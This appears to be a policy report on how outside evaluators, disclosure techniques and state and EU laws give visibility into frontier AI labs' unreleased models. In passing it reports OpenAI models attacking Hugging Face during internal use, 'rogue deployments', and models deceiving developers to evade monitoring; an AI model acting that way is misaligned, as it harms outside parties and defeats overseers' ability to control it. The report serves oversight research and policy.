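- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. At the lower levels, reviewers rely more on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI.
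- **AAL-2** requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. Reviewers at AAL-4 could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's reviews fall well short of AAL-4. In October 2025 it could not verify Anthropic's compute estimates, and in November 2026 it relied on the company's benchmark scores for models it could not test. There is no sign that Anthropic falsified these figures, but METR could not have ruled it out. To do so, reviewers would need to rerun some of the tests and confirm that they had the same model Anthropic's staff were using.

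A finding can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its model or the software around it, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They recommend that reviewers list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. The Frontier Risk Report, for example, described agents as they were in February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

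Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the paper's many authors, and all three organisations could gain work if labs adopted its proposals. But the paper also recommends that someone audit the auditors.

### Can the reviewers be independent?

METR has been unusually open about needing good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this influenced the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected to relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its account suggests that false statements are a smaller concern than missing criticisms that a reviewer less dependent on the companies would have included.

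Financial support can put pressure on a reviewer even when the company pays no fee. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Access to models is even harder to replace, because only OpenAI can offer its internal models, and a company can refuse access after a critical report.

A company that chooses its own reviewers might also pick lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies can't seek out the easiest terms, and an official body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

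Reviewers may hope to work for the company later, or come to like the people there. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before a reviewer can join a lab, similar to the year some senior American bank examiners must wait before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Reviewers could also rotate between companies, although each newcomer would have to learn how the company's systems work. Few people have the necessary skills, so banning anyone with past ties to a lab would be impractical. Charnock and colleagues therefore put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest.

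Employees also need to feel safe talking to reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the employees shared. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, reviewers will learn less from staff, whatever the reason for the firings.

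### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them on an ongoing basis, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. He saw this as a way to check that labs follow their own safety practices. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like" access at OpenAI.

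Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within about a month. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

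Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, whose embedded staff can publish without the company's approval, is closer to what Amodei described. Sam McCandlish explained, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that METR's November report on the company's speed-up came from a separate project that had begun well before the pledge. The report therefore isn't evidence of how the embedded team will work.

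### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors would see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

| Assessor | Task | Main limitation |
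|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI decides which employees it can talk to freely |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to find and fix faults in training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
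| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, the longest of the pilots whose length has been published. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it has some control over whether Apollo can publish what it learns from staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety test failed, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. thezvi quotes these terms in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

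If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

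These terms don't match Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and thezvi both concluded this, but the best evidence comes from Transluce, a participant, which wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. thezvi still welcomed the pilots as useful work by credible organisations. He objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

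The pilots give reviewers a better way to raise serious complaints than some earlier reviews did. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so OpenAI's managers can't withhold them from everyone who oversees the company. Charnock and colleagues found no formal procedure of this kind in METR's public report on its early 2026 pilot at Anthropic.

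The public will probably learn more from OpenAI's four pilots about whether its newest models behave as intended than about what they can do, because all four focus on behaviour and safeguards. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish those results. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

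## How could labs disclose more without spreading dangerous details?

A lab can tell the public what its model can do without explaining how to build or misuse it. OpenAI did this when it published its log-perplexity figures but not the research behind them. Most proposals for safer disclosure depend on this distinction, but it offers only partial protection because other researchers who learn that something is possible may work out how to do it.

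### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the finding anyway, or if they can't understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves.

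Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger and can act on it, which requires an effective defence that they can spread cheaply.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver the fix to millions of computers. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought researchers had a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker had had time to fix it.

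The case for publication is weaker for research that shows how to make a dangerous virus, because a malicious reader could use the paper long before anyone had a defence. Scientists may need years to develop a vaccine, and for some viruses, such as HIV, they have never succeeded. Publication would be easier to justify if doctors could develop a treatment quickly.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. But Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security. A paper that helps attackers slightly might still be worth publishing if it lets the public hold a lab to account.

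Even the software case has become less clear since 2020, because AI can find flaws faster than people repair them. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software by 2 November and knew of repairs for only 629, or 12%. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling the company. Still, publishing all the details at once would have given attackers a long list of unrepaired flaws.

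### Staged release and structured access

In a *staged release*, a lab publishes a weaker version of a system first and stronger ones later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The lab can stop if it sees serious misuse; otherwise, outsiders can eventually test every version. OpenAI borrowed the idea from computer security, but one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 objected that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month. OpenAI's longer delay was hard to justify by that standard, because there was nothing to repair in the meantime.

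*Structured access* lets people use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. The developer decides who may use it and for what, and can cut off anyone who misuses it. OpenAI's online service for GPT-3 was an early example. Anthropic used a much stricter version for Claude Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

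Early access gives defenders a head start. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) calls the time between a model's internal use and its release an "adaptation buffer". But a company that uses Mythos Preview to repair its own software has little reason to measure how often the model fails, and may not be free to publish what it finds. Labs could give some of this early access to independent researchers who choose their own tests and can publish the model's scores without publishing the attacks.

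### Review before publication

In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, made six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and discuss its possible consequences openly. It asked research leaders to consider those consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who spotted harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to weigh the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

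These measures could help outsiders understand the risks of published work, but they would reveal little about a lab that never submits a paper. They were therefore better suited to AI research in 2021, when labs published more of their methods, than in 2026.

### Coordinated disclosure to government and defenders

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for warning people who can respond to a dangerous capability before the public hears of it. They based it on 66 expert interviews and on how software researchers report flaws.

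Whoever discovers a dangerous capability, such as the developer, an outside evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably within the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to people who could reduce the danger, such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary model that becomes much better at attacking critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The developer notices the improvement partway through training and tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the developer's tests and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and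 does little damage with it.

The developer in this example reports promptly, but a real one might not. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies worry about leaks, which could reveal trade secrets or damage their reputations. Researchers may also risk prosecution. For example, someone who tests whether a model can work out nuclear secrets might break the law if the model succeeds.

Coordinated disclosure would give officials more information about frontier AI, but everyone else might learn nothing for a long time. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers also report safety information to other companies and civil society, which would let more people question officials' judgement.

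### Embargoes with an end date

An *embargo* delays publication until an agreed date or event. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker and gives it time to fix the flaw. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, note that leading groups, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines. Once a fix is available, researchers commonly wait another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix.

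The deadline puts pressure on the maker and prevents a temporary secret from becoming permanent. An AI lab could similarly announce that it was withholding a finding for six months and say what it expected to happen in that time. If the lab published nothing by then, outsiders would know it had missed its own deadline. They can't check Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on strategic papers in this way, because they don't know which papers it covers.

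A fixed publication date works well when people can remove the danger before then. It works less well for instructions that might remain dangerous for decades, though the lab could still publish the finding on that date and leave out the instructions.

### Regular reports on internal models

Outsiders can see very little of how companies use their internal models, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) both point out.

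In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that labs tell the public when they first see that a model has reached a major new capability, without having to explain how they achieved it. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. Kokotajlo and Ball had disagreed about a Californian AI safety bill, so their joint proposal could appeal to people with quite different views on regulation.

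Under one proposal, a lab would announce major capabilities, as defined by its own safety plan. The lab could therefore avoid an announcement by setting a high threshold or delaying a test. Regular reports would make both harder. For example, a lab might publish every three months the best score by any of its models, released or not, on each of the same five tests. Outsiders would notice if it missed a quarter or dropped a test, and they could check an old score once the lab released the model. To check a model that the lab never released, they would need someone with inside access, such as an embedded evaluator.

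| Practice | What outsiders could check | What they still couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged release** | Each version once it is out | The strongest version until the last stage |
| **Structured access** | The model's behaviour, if they have access and may publish | How the lab built it, and often how it behaves without safeguards |
| **Review before publication** | Whether a paper discusses its risks | Work that the lab never submits |
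| **Coordinated disclosure** | Nothing at first, although officials may be able to test the claim | Whether labs report everything and officials act on it |
| **Embargo with an end date** | Whether the lab publishes on time | The finding itself until then |
| **Regular capability reports** | Changes over time, and old scores once the model is released | Scores of models that stay internal |

### Hash commitments

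A lab can use a *hash function* to prove that it had a finding on a certain date without revealing the finding yet. This calculation turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or construct a different file with the same string.

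The lab would follow four steps:

1. Write down the finding and add a long piece of random text.
2. Calculate the hash of the whole file.
3. Publish the hash where other people can copy it and record the date.
4. Publish the original file later, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

The random text keeps rivals from guessing the result. If a lab hashed only the sentence "Our model scored 71%", a rival could hash the same sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched the lab's.

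*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, lists hashes for many unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic said it would reveal the details after the flaws were repaired. Once it does, anyone who saved a copy of the hashes that day can confirm that Anthropic knew about those flaws by 7 April.

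Anthropic's online list had grown to 7,349 hashes by 2 November. Before the company reports a flaw to the software's maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. After the report, the public can also see how severe the flaw is. Once the embargo ends, they can see which software it affects and the type of flaw.

Anthropic takes the dates on this list from its own records and says that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that Anthropic had a finding by the time someone else saved a copy of its hash. An independent service that recorded when each hash arrived would solve this.

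A hash also doesn't show that a finding is correct. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and judged 94% of them valid, but the company had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that check. Readers also can't tell from a hash whether a model or a person found the flaw, or how much the search cost.

A dishonest lab could commit to both "our model passed" and "our model failed", then reveal whichever proved true. Anthropic's list makes such tricks easier to notice because withdrawn entries stay on it, marked as withdrawn. Labs could use a similar list for their tests of internal models. If a lab had to publish the hash of each test plan before the test and reveal every plan within a year, tests that went badly would be harder to hide.

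### Zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike a hash, which hides a claim until later, a *zero-knowledge proof* lets people check a claim immediately without learning the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example in which someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Anyone can check that the program produced 5 but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

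Google used such a proof in March 2026. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That was nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They wanted people to replace vulnerable systems soon, but did not want to publish the attack. They also worried that a claim without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies.

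The secret was a *circuit*, a sequence of operations for the quantum computer. The proof worked as follows:

1. Google published a program that simulates such circuits on an ordinary computer.
2. It gave the program its secret circuit for one essential part of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve.
3. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and would have stopped if any answer had been wrong.
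4. The program counted the qubits and operations and confirmed that they were below published limits.
5. Google published a short mathematical proof that the program had run correctly and reached the end. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

Random tests can miss rare errors. A circuit that failed on 1 in 1,000 inputs would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts, but one that failed on 1 in 10,000 would pass about 41% of the time. Such rare errors matter little here, because the attack can work despite occasional ones.

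The proof established only the computing resources needed for one part of the attack, which is less than Google's headline claim. The number of physical qubits and the running time of a few minutes also depend on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) still considered the proof a reasonable answer to a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

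### The forged proof

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. Google's checking software accepted it.

| | Google's circuit with fewer operations | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (the most expensive operations) | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

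Trail of Bits had found mistakes in Google's simulator, not a better attack. It gave an operation an invalid code, which made the simulator carry out the operation without counting it and hid nearly 6 million Toffoli gates. It also erased information in a way that a real quantum computer could not.

Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But before the fix, nobody could have told the forged proof from an honest one by running the check. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof can check a result without taking the scientist's word for it, but they still have to trust the program, the software that runs it and the people who inspected both. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator with good instructions.

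### How long Google's secret lasted

About two months after Google's paper, a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published circuits that needed similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He had worked out the main ideas from Google's earlier papers on a related subject. Craig Gidney, who had found the original improvement at Google and had not expected the secret to last the year, congratulated him in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026).

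Gidney no longer favours such proofs for this kind of research. He thinks that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that merely knowing a solution exists can help them find it. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

The proof still gave defenders a credible warning two months before the details became public. But they will need years to replace their cryptography, so two months of secrecy protected them very little.

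An AI lab could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model achieved a given score on a hidden test. Proving every step of a calculation takes a lot of computing power, though, and a large model performs an enormous number of steps. The proof also wouldn't show that the test was good or that the model hadn't been trained on the questions.

Neither hashes nor zero-knowledge proofs can show that a lab has disclosed everything important. A lab could prove a claim about its second-best model and never mention the best one. Someone would have to inspect the lab's records to discover the omission.

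### Did voluntary restraint last?

In the 1970s, American university researchers began publishing powerful new encryption methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, feared that other governments would use them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse.

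Some researchers cooperated, but a single person could release what the others had agreed to withhold. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed not to publish it after the NSA objected. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year, and cryptographers now routinely publish without asking the NSA.

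Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments.

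The scientists and journals held the papers back while experts discussed them, but nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to health officials and scientists who needed them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The board reconsidered revised versions of the papers in March and supported publishing both, though it was divided over Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

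In both cases, voluntary restraint delayed publication but did not prevent it. The H5N1 case also shows why a lab should decide who will receive withheld details before it needs to withhold any. AI labs may keep secrets longer than these scientists did, because university researchers build careers by publishing, while companies often profit from withholding results. For labs, an end date may therefore matter more because it limits needless secrecy than because it commits them to wait.

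### Would more disclosure make things worse?

Disclosure might speed up a race between labs. A company that learns a rival is ahead may cut corners to catch up, even if the rival reveals only a score. But companies without reliable information may overestimate each other and race anyway. Publishing scores could therefore speed up the race or slow it, whereas publishing methods would clearly help rivals.

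The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks publishing nearly everything would weaken the AI race, because a lab would gain little from finding a better method if everyone else could immediately copy it. In its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, labs would share their methods and experiments as part of a deal between the United States and China to limit AI development, but would keep model weights secret. To protect the weights, the plan would let a research data centre send out only about a megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a trillion-byte model. The public would also have a record of everything sent out.

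This argument applies only if nearly all labs take part. If only one lab published its methods, it would give up its lead without removing anyone else's reason to race. An accepted drawback of the plan is that secret projects would learn from the published work. The plan's very rough estimates are that about 67% of progress in methods would leak under full openness, 47% if labs published only filtered reports, and 14% under extreme secrecy. These estimates come from people who say they aren't security experts, but if the figures are even approximately right, filtering would protect less than labs might hope.

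Hostile governments might also learn from disclosures which lab has a model worth stealing, much as Gidney feared that criminals would learn whom to threaten. Labs could reduce this danger by telling their own government first, delaying the public report or leaving out the lab's name, although readers could often guess the name because there are so few frontier labs. Secrecy may also protect less than it appears to. AI Frontiers notes that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about the design of its models. If spies can do the same, secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed.

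Labs might also disclose a great deal without revealing anything unfavorable. The AI Futures Project says even full openness could make this worse, because a lab that couldn't hide bad results might stop running the tests that produce them. The best remedy is to let outsiders choose some of the tests and require the lab to run them on a fixed schedule. A lab could still prepare for the tests it expected, so the outsiders would have to change some of them each time.

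Outsiders also need to be able to ask questions that they can't justify in advance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee writes that METR had to link every question for its report on four companies clearly to a particular risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. The employee would prefer full openness but expects to have to settle for outside audits, because full openness would give away companies' extremely valuable secrets and much of the United States' lead over China.

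## What must companies reveal by law about unreleased systems?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some disclosures compulsory, while labs can stop voluntary ones at any time. The three states require the largest developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from their internal models, which the officials keep confidential. EU law may require more, but its wording is unclear about models that a company never sells. Under all four laws, a company can usually avoid telling the public how capable an internal model is.

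### Companies and models that the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first, and the New York and Illinois laws share much of its wording. All three apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4. The count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

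The laws mainly cover *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping human control. A lab doesn't have to report that an internal model has solved a famous mathematical problem, or that its research has sped up, unless this is part of an assessment of such a risk.

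Efficiency gains could also put capable models outside the laws' scope. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for pretraining, a lab could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations 16 months later using a quarter of the compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the Legislature would have to adopt them.

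### Training, internal use and release

None of the three states requires a company to report anything about a model just because the company trained it. From 2027, large developers must register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, but the registration covers their owners, offices and contacts rather than their models.

More usefully, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the company can choose itself in California but which officials must agree to in New York and Illinois.

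The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. But each large developer must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, for example by skipping an assessment it promised there, but the company can still choose to promise very little.

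Thomas Woodside, whose organisation sponsored SB 53, told Transformer that outsiders have no way to know what companies put in the Californian summaries. A single AI science adviser at the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews them.

Companies must tell the public more when they release a model, through a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A limited release to selected customers also counts, but giving a model to an outsider mainly for testing does not. A lab can therefore let METR evaluate an internal model without publishing a report on it.

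### Incidents and the attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not available to the public. The harm came from internal use, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

Even laws that cover internal use may not require developers to report such an attack. California requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But stolen model weights or a loss of control count as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. In a post quoted by Transformer, Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law,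 concluded that the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not qualify under any of the three laws.

California's lawmakers had considered a broader definition of an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, one of which limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every small failure, but officials may not hear about a near miss that would have warned them of something worse.

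### When the EU's rules begin

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company's duties depend on whether it has placed a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, even for free. A company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service.

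Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, excludes some models that a company uses only for internal processes. But models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The recital also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

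The EU AI Act may or may not cover a frontier model that a lab uses only internally. Apollo Research argues that the Act covers most internal use, because labs build their models into internal systems and give them tools and permissions. Apollo accepts an exception for models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A lab could claim that exception for a model that helps design its successors, but the claim would be weaker if the model also wrote code for commercial products.

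Article 52 of the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk. The notice could be due before training ends. A company that never planned to market the model might argue that it was not a "provider" under the Act.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act.

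Companies that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An attack like the one on Hugging Face therefore seems more likely to be reportable in the EU than in the three states, if the Act covers the model. The public might not hear of it, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their model reports only "as necessary", according to LexBlog.

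### The four laws compared

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026. New York's governor has also signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act. The table shows the law as of November 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
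| **Training** | No report on the model | Company registers | Company registers | Notice to the Commission above a computing threshold |
| **Internal use** | Summary of risk assessments, normally quarterly | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit | Unclear; full duties if the Act applies |
| **Release** | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report | Model report before release |
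| **Incident** | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 or 5 days for the types above |
| **Who receives confidential reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident reports | AI Office |
| **What the public sees about internal use** | General framework | General framework, and more if the state requires it | General framework and redacted audit from 2028 | Summary if necessary |

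Neither California nor New York requires audits. California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. One advantage of New York's law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is that the new office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could tell companies what their summaries must contain. Pozza, Scott and White call some of the differences from California's law a "marked departure" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

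The fines are modest. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company subject to the main duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### One model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Staff use it to write code and run experiments from January to June 2028, then replace it. The developer never releases the model, and no reportable incident occurs.

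| | The public | A regulator | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | The company's general framework | About two summaries of risk from internal use | No audit required |
| **New York** | The same, unless new rules require more | About two summaries, and more if new rules require it | No audit required |
| **Illinois** | The framework, and later a redacted audit report | About two summaries, and the redacted audit report | Records needed to check compliance, including unredacted versions of published documents |
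| **EU, if the Act applies** | Perhaps a summary | A model report and evidence that the company manages the risks | No yearly compliance audit like Illinois's |
| **EU, if the research exception applies** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The regulators in the three states might not learn much about this model. A company has to summarise its assessments of risk from its internal models, but it doesn't have to list each model or give its benchmark scores. One summary could cover several models.

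The Illinois auditor would probably learn the most, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, although the company can pay for the audit. The auditor would check whether the company had sent its summaries and followed its framework, but would not have to judge whether the framework was good.

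The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If it received the report in December 2028, the public might first read about the model in January 2029, a year after staff began using it and six months after they stopped. The company could redact the model's name and capabilities as trade secrets, so the published copy might not show that the model had existed.

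### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Many companies had published safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 frameworks. All covered safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or outside party. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

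In their safety frameworks, companies mostly promise to test and protect models, and they can keep those promises without telling the public anything about a particular model. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A promise to publish the test result that put the model at that level would help outsiders more.

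Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and based the new version partly on published risk reports, including the August report that METR compared with the private version. Outsiders can learn about internal progress between releases from such reports, but Anthropic decides how much of the evidence to include.

California's law now requires a large developer to follow its published framework or risk a fine. If a company's framework promised quarterly capability scores for its internal models, the state could enforce that promise. Companies may therefore prefer to promise little. A company could also delete the promise, provided it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

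### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

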